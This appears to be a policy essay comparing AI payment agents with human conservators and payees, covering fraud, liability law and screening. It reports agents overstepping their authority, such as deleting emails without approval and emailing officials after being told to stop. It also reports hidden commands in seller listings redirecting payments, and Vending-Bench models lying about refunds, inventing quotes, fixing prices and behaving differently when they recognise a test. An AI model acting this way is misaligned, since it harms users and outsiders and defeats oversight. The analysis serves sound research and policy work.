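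Ten of the 175 failures in the tests by Chen and colleagues consisted mainly of paying on an expired quote or buying from a seller the client had not approved. So agents have exceeded their authority both in tests and in real businesses, but the companies that owned those businesses were looking for such failures and had staff watching.

Human managers also overstep their authority. Parks took $22,000 in fees from one client without the court's approval, and Silgjord told a bank that she was a fiduciary when she was not. Both stood to gain, whereas Mona and Claudius seem to have overstepped while trying to get the job done. That might make their conduct harder to spot, because there is no unexplained personal spending to reveal it.

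### Deception by outsiders

Staff and journalists have easily talked shopkeeping agents out of money. In late 2025, reporters at the Wall Street Journal persuaded an AI vending machine to give away its entire stock, a loss of hundreds of dollars. At Anthropic, an employee told Claudius, a shopkeeping agent, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted to name the agent's new AI manager "Big Dawg". After a further suggestion, Claudius announced that a human employee called Mihir had become chief executive, and the organisers had to take the post back.

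Anthropic had created that AI manager, Seymour Cash, to stop Claudius being so generous. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic concluded that Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius, since both ran on the same model. Ayudando's board had a similar weakness because most of its members were Harris and her family.

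An agent can also obey a command hidden in something it reads. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which up to 100 customers' agents dealt with the agents of up to 300 restaurants or contractors. Some businesses put false credentials, invented reviews or hidden commands in their descriptions. The commands often led GPT-4o and two small open-weight models to send every payment to the manipulative business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the manipulation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it but was somewhat vulnerable to the more forceful commands.

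Those models are all more than a year old. The best current models do well against the dishonest sellers in *Agent Money Benchmark*, but GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the table above, passed only two of 26 adversarial tasks. That benchmark mostly tested prices and deliveries, so it is only indirect evidence of how models respond to hidden commands.

Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, point out that a seller with the right web address, the right account and a real product can still overcharge, and that no identity check will detect it. They defined 20 types of fraud, including six in which the seller is who it claims to be. Their detector, although set to limit false alarms, wrongly flagged 6.5% of honest payments and did no better than chance on eight of the 20 types.

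They also found that having a person review a payment cost about a dollar, or 143 times the median payment of $0.007. That rules out human review for an agent that buys data by the page. But the retired woman's $2,100 a month probably goes to ten or twenty bills, and a dollar each would be a tolerable price for checking the unusual ones.

Open persuasion has cost real businesses money, although the people doing it were mostly testers having fun. The hidden commands redirected payments in a simulation. Human managers fall for false invoices and fraudulent phone calls much as agents fall for a plausible story. A human equivalent of the hidden command is harder to find, but the nearest may be a forged court letter, which a conservator would obey because it seemed to come from the court.

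### Favouring a seller or the provider

Henry's Turkey Service, which managed the men's benefits and also charged them for room and board, is the clearest human example of a manager who favours the other side of a deal. An AI agent can favour a seller even when it has no financial interest in the sale.

In the simulated market, Bansal and colleagues found that every model was strongly biased toward the first offer. Agents accepted it 60% to 100% of the time and seldom took the third. A business could therefore win customers by replying quickly instead of charging less. When the search tool returned 100 results instead of three, customers' benefit (the value of what they got, minus the price) fell by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The market was artificial and the customers' needs were simple, but a conservator who hires the first plumber to call back makes much the same mistake.

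An agent that bargains poorly also loses money to the other side. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The employees then swapped the actual goods.

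Anthropic ran three more versions of the market in parallel, without exchanging any goods. In two of these it randomly gave some people Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Opus 4.5. Across the four versions, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average, and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was only $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

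People with the weaker agent did not notice, and rated their deals as just as fair. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed markets, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so a market full of companies trying to make money might produce larger gaps. The result suggests that the retired woman could learn little from her own satisfaction about whether the agent was getting her good prices.

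None of these experiments showed an agent deliberately steering money to its own provider. But running the agent can cost far more than the things it buys. On the research questions in *Agent Money Benchmark*, Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of less than one cent on data but cost $2.20 to run. The running costs of Andon Labs' café and shop have also been high relative to their takings. A professional conservator who bills for every trip to the bank can drain a small estate in the same way, whether or not the bills are honest. Parks billed for some trips that never took place. No one has shown that an AI agent pads its work like that.

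So far, the evidence that agents favour sellers comes from experiments. Real goods changed hands in *Project Deal*, but its comparison between strong and weak agents is based on deals that nobody carried out.

### False reporting

Moore kept the fraud at Ayudando going by sending VA forged bank statements. Agents have also produced false expense reports, though rarely and on a tiny scale. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, an incorrect expense report was the main fault in ten of the 175 failures. Another 12 involved bad or untraceable data, or a failed delivery that the agent reported as received. These may well have been bookkeeping mistakes, but the owner would still have the wrong figures.

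The evidence of deliberate lying comes mainly from Vending-Bench, a simulation that Andon Labs designed. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices and answers customers' emails, and its score is the final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, and each model's score is the average of five runs. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents operate in the same location and can email and trade with one another.

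In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 set a record in the solo version, with an average balance of $11,182, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. In a competitive round it finished second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented rival quotes when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces with other agents. It refunded customers only $8.54 over six competitive runs. GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still finished ahead. At one point Opus 5 decided to leave refund requests unanswered because that saved money and it saw no obvious punishment. The simulation had an address for complaints to management, but every message got the same automatic reply and led to no action.

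Newer models have not steadily become more honest in this test. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all lied about paying refunds. In May 2026, Opus 4.8 stopped doing this but still sometimes fixed prices with rivals. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) then found that Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper competing quote that did not exist. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic announced in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. That may be true on Anthropic's own tests, but they evidently did not predict how Opus 5 would behave with a profit target and no supervision.

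There are reasons to discount these results. Fable 5 had identified its environment as a simulation, and at one point reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were not real. The agents' only goal was to make money, and a person given the same instructions might also have cut corners. The agents lied to suppliers, customers and rivals, mostly for the benefit of the businesses they were running, whereas Moore lied to the agency that was supposed to protect her clients.

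Outside simulations, Mona's emails to the licensing officials are the clearest case of an agent deceiving someone, and again the victims were outsiders. False reports to the owner have appeared only in tests, though an owner who relies on her agent's own summaries would have trouble discovering a false one.

Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs tentatively suggested that the model may have been avoiding conduct that is easy to detect, rather than conduct that does the most harm. One set of simulations cannot settle whether this explanation is right, but if it is, an agent's honesty would depend partly on whether anyone could check what it said.

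## Deciding who answers for an AI agent's conduct

A conservator or payee answers personally for what happens to the owner's money. One court removed Hellman and ordered her to repay, and others sent Parks and Harris to prison. The penalties often came years late, and Harris had little left to repay with. But it was clear whom to punish, because each of them had accepted the job and its duties.

With an AI agent, it is less obvious who that person is. Suppose someone sends the retired woman's agent a false invoice for $900 of roof repairs. The invoice looks genuine and she has allowed the agent to pay household bills of up to $1,000, so it pays by bank transfer. The fraudster disappears with three months of her surplus. She gave the permission, the provider sold her the agent, another company may have trained the model, and her bank sent the money. Any of them could bear the loss.

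### Why the software cannot answer for itself

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others. In the standard American definition, as given by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, an agency relationship exists when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents. The agent then owes the principal duties, including loyalty, and can bind her to contracts.

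An AI payment agent is not an agent in this sense. Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, writes that such a system "lacks capacity to be an 'agent' in a common law agency relationship". Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, quotes her and explains that software cannot hold a duty or form an intent. Software also cannot appear in court or pay damages, so a judgment against it would be worth nothing to the retired woman.

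A legislature could declare AI systems to be legal persons, as it has done with companies. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan that considers this option. The law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, including Roman associations, corporations, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. All of them have acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. Rajagopalan concludes that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling AI agents. A law could require an AI "person" to hold money for compensation, but whoever supplied the money would be the one paying.

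Even if software could take on a fiduciary's duties, it might not fulfil them. *AI Agents are not ready*, a paper based on American agency law, argues that current systems fail at all four main duties: loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. The café manager Mona failed at obedience when it kept writing to officials in employees' names after someone had told it to stop.

Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic. They argue that ordinary software engineering addresses several of agency law's concerns, arguably more strongly than legal discipline does for a human agent. They point particularly to client–server designs, in which a program has to send its requests to another computer to be carried out. A bank's computer can refuse a transfer above the limit, whereas a court can only punish a conservator who has already made one. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual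 remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act so fast and are so hard to interpret. These views are compatible, since Desai and Riedl are mostly describing prevention. The false invoice was for less than the woman's limit, so the bank's computer would have allowed the payment, and someone would still have to bear the $900 loss.

### Making the user answer

If the software is a tool, the obvious person to hold responsible is its user. The woman chose the agent, enjoys the convenience and decided what it may do. Shops and utilities also need to know that an order or payment will stand, and few would deal with agents if customers could cancel any purchase by blaming the agent. And a user who bears the losses has a reason to set tight limits. Robinhood's terms hold the user responsible.

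The argument works best when the agent does what the user authorised. In February 2026, a security researcher at Meta told her agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted them anyway. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The shop's records show a valid order and the provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and both are accurate. It would be hard to say the user authorised the purchase, but the shop did nothing wrong.

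The $900 invoice falls between these cases. The woman authorised household bills of up to $1,000, but she never owed this one. If her mandate had listed the eight companies the agent could pay, the payment would clearly have been outside it. Under this approach, a few words in her setup instructions could decide who bears the $900 loss.

If she had hired a human bookkeeper who paid the invoice carelessly, the money would still have left her account, but she could have dismissed him and claimed the $900 from him. Making the user answer for an AI agent keeps the rule that the principal is bound by the agent's acts but drops the rule that the agent answers to the principal.

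### Making the provider answer as the operator

Treating software as a tool can also make the company that runs it responsible. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer a made-up refund policy, and the airline argued that the bot was legally separate from the company and responsible for its own actions. A tribunal disagreed and made Air Canada pay. Better Markets expects that after a major failure, courts will go further and hold companies to something close to strict liability, which means paying for harm whether or not they intended it or could have foreseen it.

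The cases so far only partly support that prediction. Better Markets' other example is a lawsuit by families who accuse the insurer UnitedHealth of wrongly denying care to elderly patients by using an AI model with a 90% error rate. The judge allowed the lawsuit to continue and told UnitedHealth to disclose details of the algorithm, but neither decision found the company liable. The Air Canada case also differs from the retired woman's because the chatbot spoke for the airline to a customer, while her agent acts for her. A court could therefore see the agent as her tool as easily as the provider's.

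*Mobley v. Workday*, a case about hiring software, may be closer. A job applicant sued Workday, whose software screens applications for employers. According to Lathrop GPM's *What Are Agentic AI Systems?*, the court allowed a claim that Workday was acting as the employers' agent, because they had delegated responsibility to its system and the system was doing more than a spreadsheet would. If courts extended this reasoning to payments, the provider, which can consent to a duty, appear in court and pay, would take the bookkeeper's place. But the court only let the claim go ahead, and the claim concerned discrimination against an applicant, whereas the retired woman would be claiming as the customer.

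The provider is also better placed than the user to prevent the loss. It chooses the model, and the tests by Chen and colleagues showed how much that choice matters when a seller is dishonest. A provider can see the same false invoice arriving in thousands of accounts and block it in all of them. It can also spread the cost of losses across its users. If one user in a thousand lost $900 in a year, repaying those losses would cost 90 cents per user.

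On the other hand, users who knew they would be repaid might become careless, and a few would send themselves false invoices. A provider that had to cover every loss might refuse customers with larger savings, or ask for approval so often that the agent became useless. Some agents have no provider in the ordinary sense. Anyone can download an open-source agent such as OpenClaw and run it at home, but a user who does so has no company to ask for the $900.

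### Making developers and deployers fiduciaries

Strict liability would cover losses however they arose, while a fiduciary duty is aimed at a company that uses its position against the customer. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, proposes that American law should make fiduciaries of both developers, who train the models, and deployers, the providers that offer agents to users.

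They worry most about losses the user never sees. An AI travel agent might book a hotel that belongs to its provider's partner without mentioning a cheaper one with better reviews. They also note that Amazon does not tell users how its shopping agent weighs Amazon's products against others. They argue that disclosure alone would not solve this, because it only helps people who have the time and skill to study it and another service to switch to. They think courts are unlikely to impose the duty, because agency law requires the principal to control the agent directly and a user does not directly control a software company. Congress would therefore have to create the duty.

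Genasci Smith and colleagues list four obligations:

- Disclose commercial relationships, such as referral fees, that could influence the agent.
- Do not steer users to the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests.
- Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- Obtain the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, or actions in sensitive areas such as finance.

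The duty would apply only while an agent acts with delegated authority, and only within that authority. This limit follows federal pension law, which makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. Genasci Smith and colleagues would begin with finance and healthcare, where companies already balance duties to clients against duties to shareholders.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Conversational systems are designed to seem like attentive advisers, and people confide in them as they would in a lawyer or doctor. Erickson argues that companies that design them this way take on an adviser's responsibilities. This argument is persuasive for a chatbot that recommends a loan but less so for an agent that silently pays the electricity bill, where the Stanford argument from delegated authority is stronger.

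Erickson considers three objections. The first is that nobody owes a duty of loyalty for selling a hammer. Erickson replies that a hammer does not give advice on every part of a person's life, and that the duty would fall on the company in any case. The second is that the duty would be unworkable or would hold back the industry. Erickson replies that law firms and medical practices could have said the same, and they manage. The comparison is imperfect, because a lawyer can ask each client what she wants, whereas a company with millions of users has to write most of its answers in advance. The third is that a loyal agent might overrule its user for her own good. Erickson wants the agent to warn and advise, and to refuse only in extreme cases, but admits that the line is hard to draw. The retired woman should be able to send $900 to an unreliable nephew if she wants to, because the money is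 hers.

The false invoice shows a limit of the proposal. Nobody at the provider gained from the payment, so it did not breach the duty of loyalty. Erickson accepts that fiduciaries make honest mistakes. The woman would have to argue either that a $900 payment to an unfamiliar roofer needed her consent under the fourth Stanford obligation, or that the provider breached a separate duty of care. She would have a better claim if the agent had quietly chosen a more expensive electricity supplier that paid the provider a commission. But she would probably never find out, and if she did, the sum might be too small to sue over. Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge that private lawsuits would not be enough, and they want companies to report unauthorised actions and financial damage to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency.

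### Sharing liability along the chain

All of these proposals hold one side responsible, or at most the companies on one side. *Acting with AI* (2026) rejects single-party answers and examines how the user's instructions, the developer's choices and the system's design combined to cause the harm. It also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which the system should check its limits, be open about what it doesn't know, act on current facts and keep a log that investigators can use. In the case of the roof invoice, a court might ask whether the woman set a careless limit, whether the model was unusually easy to fool, and whether the provider checked new payees.

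Sharing liability fits how these systems are made. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with parties who secretly influence a user's agent, though she would adapt that law rather than abandon it. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes how this can happen. Without the user's knowledge, a developer can write instructions that make a shopping agent favour shops that share revenue with the developer, or an attacker can manipulate the agent through the text it reads.

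Working out each company's share of the responsibility can be expensive. Experts could easily charge more than $900 to find out whether the model or the provider's settings caused the payment. Joint liability, which courts already use for defective products, avoids part of this problem. The injured person can usually claim the full amount from any responsible company, and the companies then settle the shares among themselves.

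For ordinary household losses, the best arrangement is probably a version of this in which the provider repays the user first and then claims the money back from the developer, the bank or the fraudster. The woman deals with one company that she already knows, and the companies that have the logs argue among themselves about the cause. The provider could still refuse to pay if she had lied or ignored a clear warning. Bonds and insurance would help ensure that it had the money to repay her.

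### Current rules on unauthorised payments

American payment law divides losses between the customer and the bank, and has no separate category for AI companies. Under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a bank must generally refund a transfer if someone other than the customer made it without authority and the customer got no benefit from it. But the rule doesn't cover transfers made by someone the customer gave her card or login to, unless she had already told the bank that this person no longer had her permission.

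The $900 transfer probably falls outside this protection. If the agent is the woman's tool, she made the payment herself. If the law treats the agent like a person to whom she gave her login, the exclusion applies. The result would probably be different if the fraudster had used the invoice to trick the agent into revealing the login and had then made the transfer. Her loss would then be limited to $50 if she told the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and generally to $500 if she was slower. If she left a fraudulent transfer unreported for more than 60 days after the bank sent the statement showing it, she could lose everything the fraudster took after those 60 days. An owner who stops reading her statements because she has an agent therefore takes a legal risk as well as a practical one. If she dismisses the agent, she should tell the bank as well as the provider.

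She would have been better off if the agent had paid by credit card. Federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50 and lets her dispute a charge for services she never received, generally within 60 days of the statement. So her protection depends more on how the agent paid than on who was at fault.

Since October 2024, banks in Britain have had to refund most consumers whom a fraudster deceives into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. Those rules were designed for deceived people, and it is uncertain how they apply when a fraudster deceives only the AI agent. Under EU law, the question is whether the payer consented to the transaction, which again depends on the wording of the mandate.

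American regulators have not yet filled the gap. In April 2026, the banking agencies revised their guidance on banks' models for the first time in 15 years but left out AI agents, an omission that Better Markets criticised. Companies are developing technical solutions, such as Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records the limits that a user approved. Luitel points out that the protocol provides evidence for a dispute but does not determine who bears the loss.

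### The AI AGENT Act

The most direct attempt at federal law is the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. He is its only sponsor, and the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

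The bill's main purpose is to open large online platforms to outside agents. Users could appoint an agent to act for them on a platform "on the same terms as a user", which would matter to people whose banks refuse their agents. In return, agents and their providers would take on duties much like a conservator's. The details that follow come from the June draft released by Senator Mark Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the same main duties in the bill as introduced.

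The draft defines a "custodial user agent" as software that a user expressly authorises to deal with a large platform on her behalf "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Such an agent must not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm or go against her directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person. It must also keep real-time records of what it does for her and show them to her on request, except any she has told it to delete. No contract or terms of service can waive these duties, so a provider could not escape them with a clause that makes the customer assume all the risk.

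Providers would have to register with the FTC, which could remove them for violations. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines, so a flaw in one widely used agent could become very expensive. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have 180 days after the bill became law to identify or write standards for several kinds of service, including personal finance. The standards would cover how an agent proves its identity and its user's permission, how the user withdraws that permission immediately, and how to create records that others can audit.

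Genasci Smith and colleagues noticed that the June draft did not require providers to follow NIST's standards, and suggested making compliance a condition of registration. NIST has started work on agent identity, but Luitel reports that its first effort covers agents inside organisations and leaves out those from untrusted outside sources. It would therefore not yet cover a consumer's agent dealing with a bank and a roofer.

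The draft has other gaps that would affect the retired woman. A platform counts as large only if it has more than 50 million customers in the United States. Robinhood, with roughly 29 million, would be too small, and so would most local utilities. Someone who runs her own agent counts as its provider, so the duties meant to protect her would fall on her. The draft also places most of the duties on the agent itself, which is the problem DeMott identified. The provider has to take "reasonable measures" to make the agent comply, and a "pattern or practice" of violations counts against the provider, but a single false invoice is unlikely to qualify.

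Above all, Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not establish when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. If it passed, the woman might have a right to see the records, a place to complain and a good argument that paying a fake roofer was careless, but the bill would not settle who owed her the $900.

### When a human manager delegates to AI

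The law is clearer when a human professional uses the software on the owner's behalf. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) examines a wealth manager who uses AI to choose investments and services for a client. The manager is both the client's agent and the AI's principal. Existing EU and Swiss rules keep the firm responsible even when software assesses whether an investment suits the client.

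Information can get lost twice before it reaches the AI, because the client may not tell the manager everything and the manager may not pass on everything the client said. Kurz and colleagues tested this in a simulation of eight decisions under four invented client mandates. They removed or changed parts of the instructions and compared the resulting choices with the original mandate. The program followed the altered instructions exactly, so the fault lay with the instructions. Leaving out the client's debts and other liabilities led to two choices that would have left the client short of ready cash. Changing the weight given to the client's interests relative to the manager's altered four choices that otherwise broke no rule.

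The program could also work against the client when its instructions were complete. Kurz and colleagues told it to maximise a combination of the client's and the manager's outcomes. In six of the eight decisions, it chose a more expensive level of service than was best for the client. By the simulation's measure, this cost clients between €1,178 and €2,264 per decision and left managers better off by between €3,062 and €10,381. The cases were invented, so the amounts are weak evidence about real firms. The method has the advantage of putting the manager's interest in writing, where a reviewer can see it. A court would probably not let a conservator give an AI agent such a goal, because a conservator may not trade the owner's interests for her own profit.

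If a Swiss firm knows too little about a client to judge whether an investment is suitable, it must tell the client so, whereas EU rules forbid a firm in that position to make a recommendation at all. An AI agent that guesses the missing information could therefore put its human principal in breach of the law, even if the guess is right.

A daughter who is her father's conservator might use an AI agent to pay his bills. If it pays the $900 invoice, the court would presumably still expect her to answer for the payment, and ask whether she chose the agent sensibly and checked its work. She might then claim the money from the agent's provider. The lawyer in the District of Columbia whose secretary forged cheques had delegated in much the same way.

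Agents can delegate too. Uber already has a supervising agent that hands tasks to more specialised ones. Warner's draft would forbid an agent to pass its authority to another company's system unless the user specifically agreed and the second agent took on the same duties. Without this rule, the retired woman could give one agent permission to pay her bills and find that a different company's agent had paid the roofer. The rule does not cover agents from the same provider, which is reasonable if that provider answers for all of them.

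## Choosing the manager and limiting its powers

A rule about who repays the retired woman's $900 helps her only after the money is gone. Courts and SSA also try to prevent losses by rejecting unsuitable managers and restricting what the others can do without permission. Screening has a poor record, and restrictions look more useful for overseeing AI agents because a bank can enforce them whether or not the manager is trustworthy.

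### Screening payees

Before SSA appoints a payee, its staff must verify the applicant's identity, obtain information about serious criminal convictions and find out whether the agency has ever removed the applicant as a payee for misusing benefits. They also interview the applicant face to face where practicable, according to the Congressional Research Service. The beneficiary can appeal the agency's choice of payee.

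The Social Security Administration's (SSA) current regulation, *Who may not serve as a representative payee?*, bars most applicants who have a felony conviction for any of twelve kinds of crime, including robbery, forgery, identity theft, and abuse or neglect. A conviction does not automatically disqualify some close relatives, such as a parent with custody of the child, but SSA still considers it. SSA must repeat the criminal checks at least every five years for payees who do not fall under these exceptions (SSA, *Prohibiting Persons With Certain Criminal Convictions From Serving as Representative Payees*, 2019).

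SSA also bars people who previously misused benefits as a payee, but it can make an exception. It can do so only if it finds that no suitable alternative exists and that the applicant is now fit to serve, and if the applicant has repaid the money or has a plan to do so. SSA must then evaluate the payee at least every three months until it is satisfied that the risk has passed. Staff instructions from the Social Security Administration (2023) allow no exception for anyone convicted of fraud in their work as a payee.

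An adult can also name in advance up to three people, in order of preference, to serve as her payee if she ever needs one. SSA considers them first but does not have to appoint them. Similarly, when the retired woman sets up her AI agent, she could name a niece for the provider to contact if she stops answering alerts.

### How screening has failed

SSA's practice has been looser than its rules. The National Research Council's *Defining and Discovering Misuse* (2007) found that some payees were still serving even though SSA knew they had misused benefits. Many were mothers of young beneficiaries, and SSA may have had nobody better to appoint.

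Poor records made it easier for other payees who had misused benefits to return. SSA staff said that documenting a typical case of misuse took at least ten hours and that nobody encouraged them to do it. They often just replaced the payee and noted that they had found a "more suitable" one. Offices can't enforce a ban on past misusers if the files don't mention the misuse. Some payees "shopped" for local offices that kept poor records.

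SSA also needs to find someone willing to serve as payee. The National Research Council's *Program Policies and Practices* (2007) inferred from SSA's policies that the agency preferred a bad payee to none. The law required local offices to keep lists of possible payees, but the researchers found none in the offices they visited. Staff sometimes picked a poor candidate because the need was urgent, and some relied on a "gut feeling". About 6.4% of payees had gone bankrupt within five years, compared with a rough estimate of 2.4% for all adults. The National Research Council's *Improving the Social Security Representative Payee Program* (2007) recommended checking credit histories as well as criminal records. The current regulation does not bar people with bad credit from serving.

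GAO's two invented applicants met the requirements for guardians in all four states it tested in 2010. One claimed a law degree and the other claimed three years at a guardianship firm that did not exist, but nobody checked either claim. Exam proctors accepted their forged driving licences. New York required a seven-hour course but did not test what the applicants had learned, and its courts relied on guardians to disclose their own convictions. In 2011 GAO told Congress that only 13 states required an independent criminal check before a court appointed a guardian. Some states may have tightened their rules since.

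Screening the manager also does not cover anyone the manager hires. The District of Columbia lawyer whose secretary forged 34 cheques had first met her while defending her against theft charges.

### Payees who sell to the owner

SSA generally refuses to appoint a creditor as payee, and it defines a creditor as anyone who provides the beneficiary with goods or services for payment. It can make an exception if the creditor poses no risk, has no substantial conflict of interest and belongs to one of six groups. These include relatives in the same household, licensed care facilities and, if SSA can find nobody else, the owner or staff of the facility where the beneficiary lives. The last group is anyone else SSA approves in writing.

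The regulation gives the example of Sharon, who rents a room to Ron at a reasonable price and has helped him with his finances for years. He has no family or friends willing to do the job, so SSA may appoint her. It would reject a landlord who wanted the job only to secure the rent and planned to give Ron whatever was left. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on an official correctly judging Sharon's motives in an interview.

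The conflict is worse when the payee runs a group home, because the same person sets the charge for room and board and decides whether the resident should pay it. The National Research Council found that some of these payees charged each resident their whole benefit, sometimes leaving a little spending money. Residents of the same home therefore paid different prices for the same service. Many of these payees had receipts for everything, so their accounts looked correct. Henry's Turkey Service had the same conflict and also controlled the men's wages.

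SSA counted anyone with up to 14 beneficiaries as an individual payee, and a person could run several homes of that size and still count as an individual. The Council wanted SSA to treat the owners of such homes as organisations, which it monitors more closely, and to reconsider letting creditors serve as payees at all. The exceptions for creditors remain in the regulation.

A manager can have the same conflict without owning the business. GAO describes an employee of a public guardian's office who took kickbacks from the man she hired to clear out clients' houses. She once told him to bill for a fictitious worker so she could collect an extra $1,500. She also placed clients in homes that belonged to her friends, nearly an hour's drive away.

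### Screening an AI agent

An AI agent has no criminal record to check, but a provider can give it thousands of trial bills, including duplicates, false invoices and bills with hidden commands, and count its mistakes. No court can test a human applicant this way. GPT-6 Luna's failures with dishonest sellers seem a better reason to reject a bill-paying agent that runs on it than a bankruptcy is to reject a daughter who applies to manage her parent's money.

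A good test result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because an agent may behave better when it recognises a test, and fraudsters will try tricks that the testers didn't think of. Testing can also be risky. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents had taken unauthorised actions outside the bounds of its tests in 19 of 122 cases, and that some had tried to deceive real people.

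A check every five years would be far too infrequent for AI agents, because providers may change the underlying model several times a year. The new model can behave worse than the old one, as Andon Labs found with price-fixing by Claude Fable 5. Providers should therefore repeat the tests each time they change the model, before the new one manages anyone's money.

Identity is harder to check, since one copy of a model is the same as the next and a copy costs almost nothing to make. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose tying an agent's identity to four things:

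- a digital fingerprint of its model
- a record of how it behaves
- a cryptographic key
- a responsible human, whose grant of authority expires after a set time

Model fingerprinting is meant to catch an operator who registers a well-behaved model, builds a good reputation and then secretly swaps in a malicious one. Payees who shopped around among SSA offices also relied on nobody linking them to their past. But providers often replace models for good reasons, and a changed fingerprint does not distinguish an upgrade from sabotage.

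The proposal is meant for open networks without a trusted intermediary. For a consumer agent from a known company, it would be simpler to register the company and make it report each change of model, along with the test results. Senator Warner's bill would create such a register at the FTC. The FTC would need to record who owns each provider to prevent the equivalent of office-shopping, in which a company it had removed returns under another name.

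### Commissions from sellers

When a seller pays commission to an AI agent's provider, the provider has the same conflict of interest as the guardian with the house clearer. Some existing rules partly cover the disclosure and anti-steering duties that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose. The FTC's guidelines on endorsements call for disclosing connections that could affect how much weight people give a recommendation, but how regulators will apply them to an agent that buys without consulting anyone is unclear. The EU bars certain large platforms from favouring their own products.

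For an agent that only pays bills, a ban on commissions seems best. The woman has already chosen her electricity supplier, so a commission could only influence a decision the agent should not be making. A ban is harder to justify for shopping agents, because commissions could fund a service that users would otherwise have to pay for. If a provider accepts commissions, its agent should show the amount beside the price before the user agrees, along with at least one alternative that pays no commission.

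Banning commissions would not remove every conflict of interest. A provider that charges by usage, as Robinhood plans to, also designs the system that decides how much of the service a user buys. A group home owner who serves as a resident's payee is in a similar position. Charging users a fixed monthly fee would avoid the problem.

### What conservators need permission to do

Courts can give a conservator less than full control. GAO notes that people under guardianship typically lose basic rights, such as signing contracts and buying or selling property. A model law from 2017, the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act, instead calls for judges to grant only the powers that the person's needs require. A man who can do his own shopping but cannot follow his investments could keep his everyday account while a conservator handles the rest. By contrast,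 Genasci Smith and colleagues write that users routinely give AI agents far more access to accounts and files than any one task requires.

A conservator should keep the owner's money in an account whose title shows who owns the money and who merely manages it. SSA recommends similar titles for payees' accounts, such as "Mary Jones by John Jones, representative payee". This shows the bank and John's creditors that the money is Mary's. Robinhood's separate accounts for agents partly serve this purpose. Even an honest provider would be commingling its users' money, as Ayudando did, if it held all their cash in one account under its own name.

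Blocked accounts are stricter. A judge forbids anyone to withdraw the money without court approval, and the bank confirms in writing that it has received the order. To steal the money, a dishonest conservator then has to deceive the judge or find a careless bank employee. Courts often accept a blocked account in place of some or all of a surety bond. But every legitimate withdrawal requires a request to the court, which can take weeks, so blocked accounts work for savings but not for everyday expenses such as groceries.

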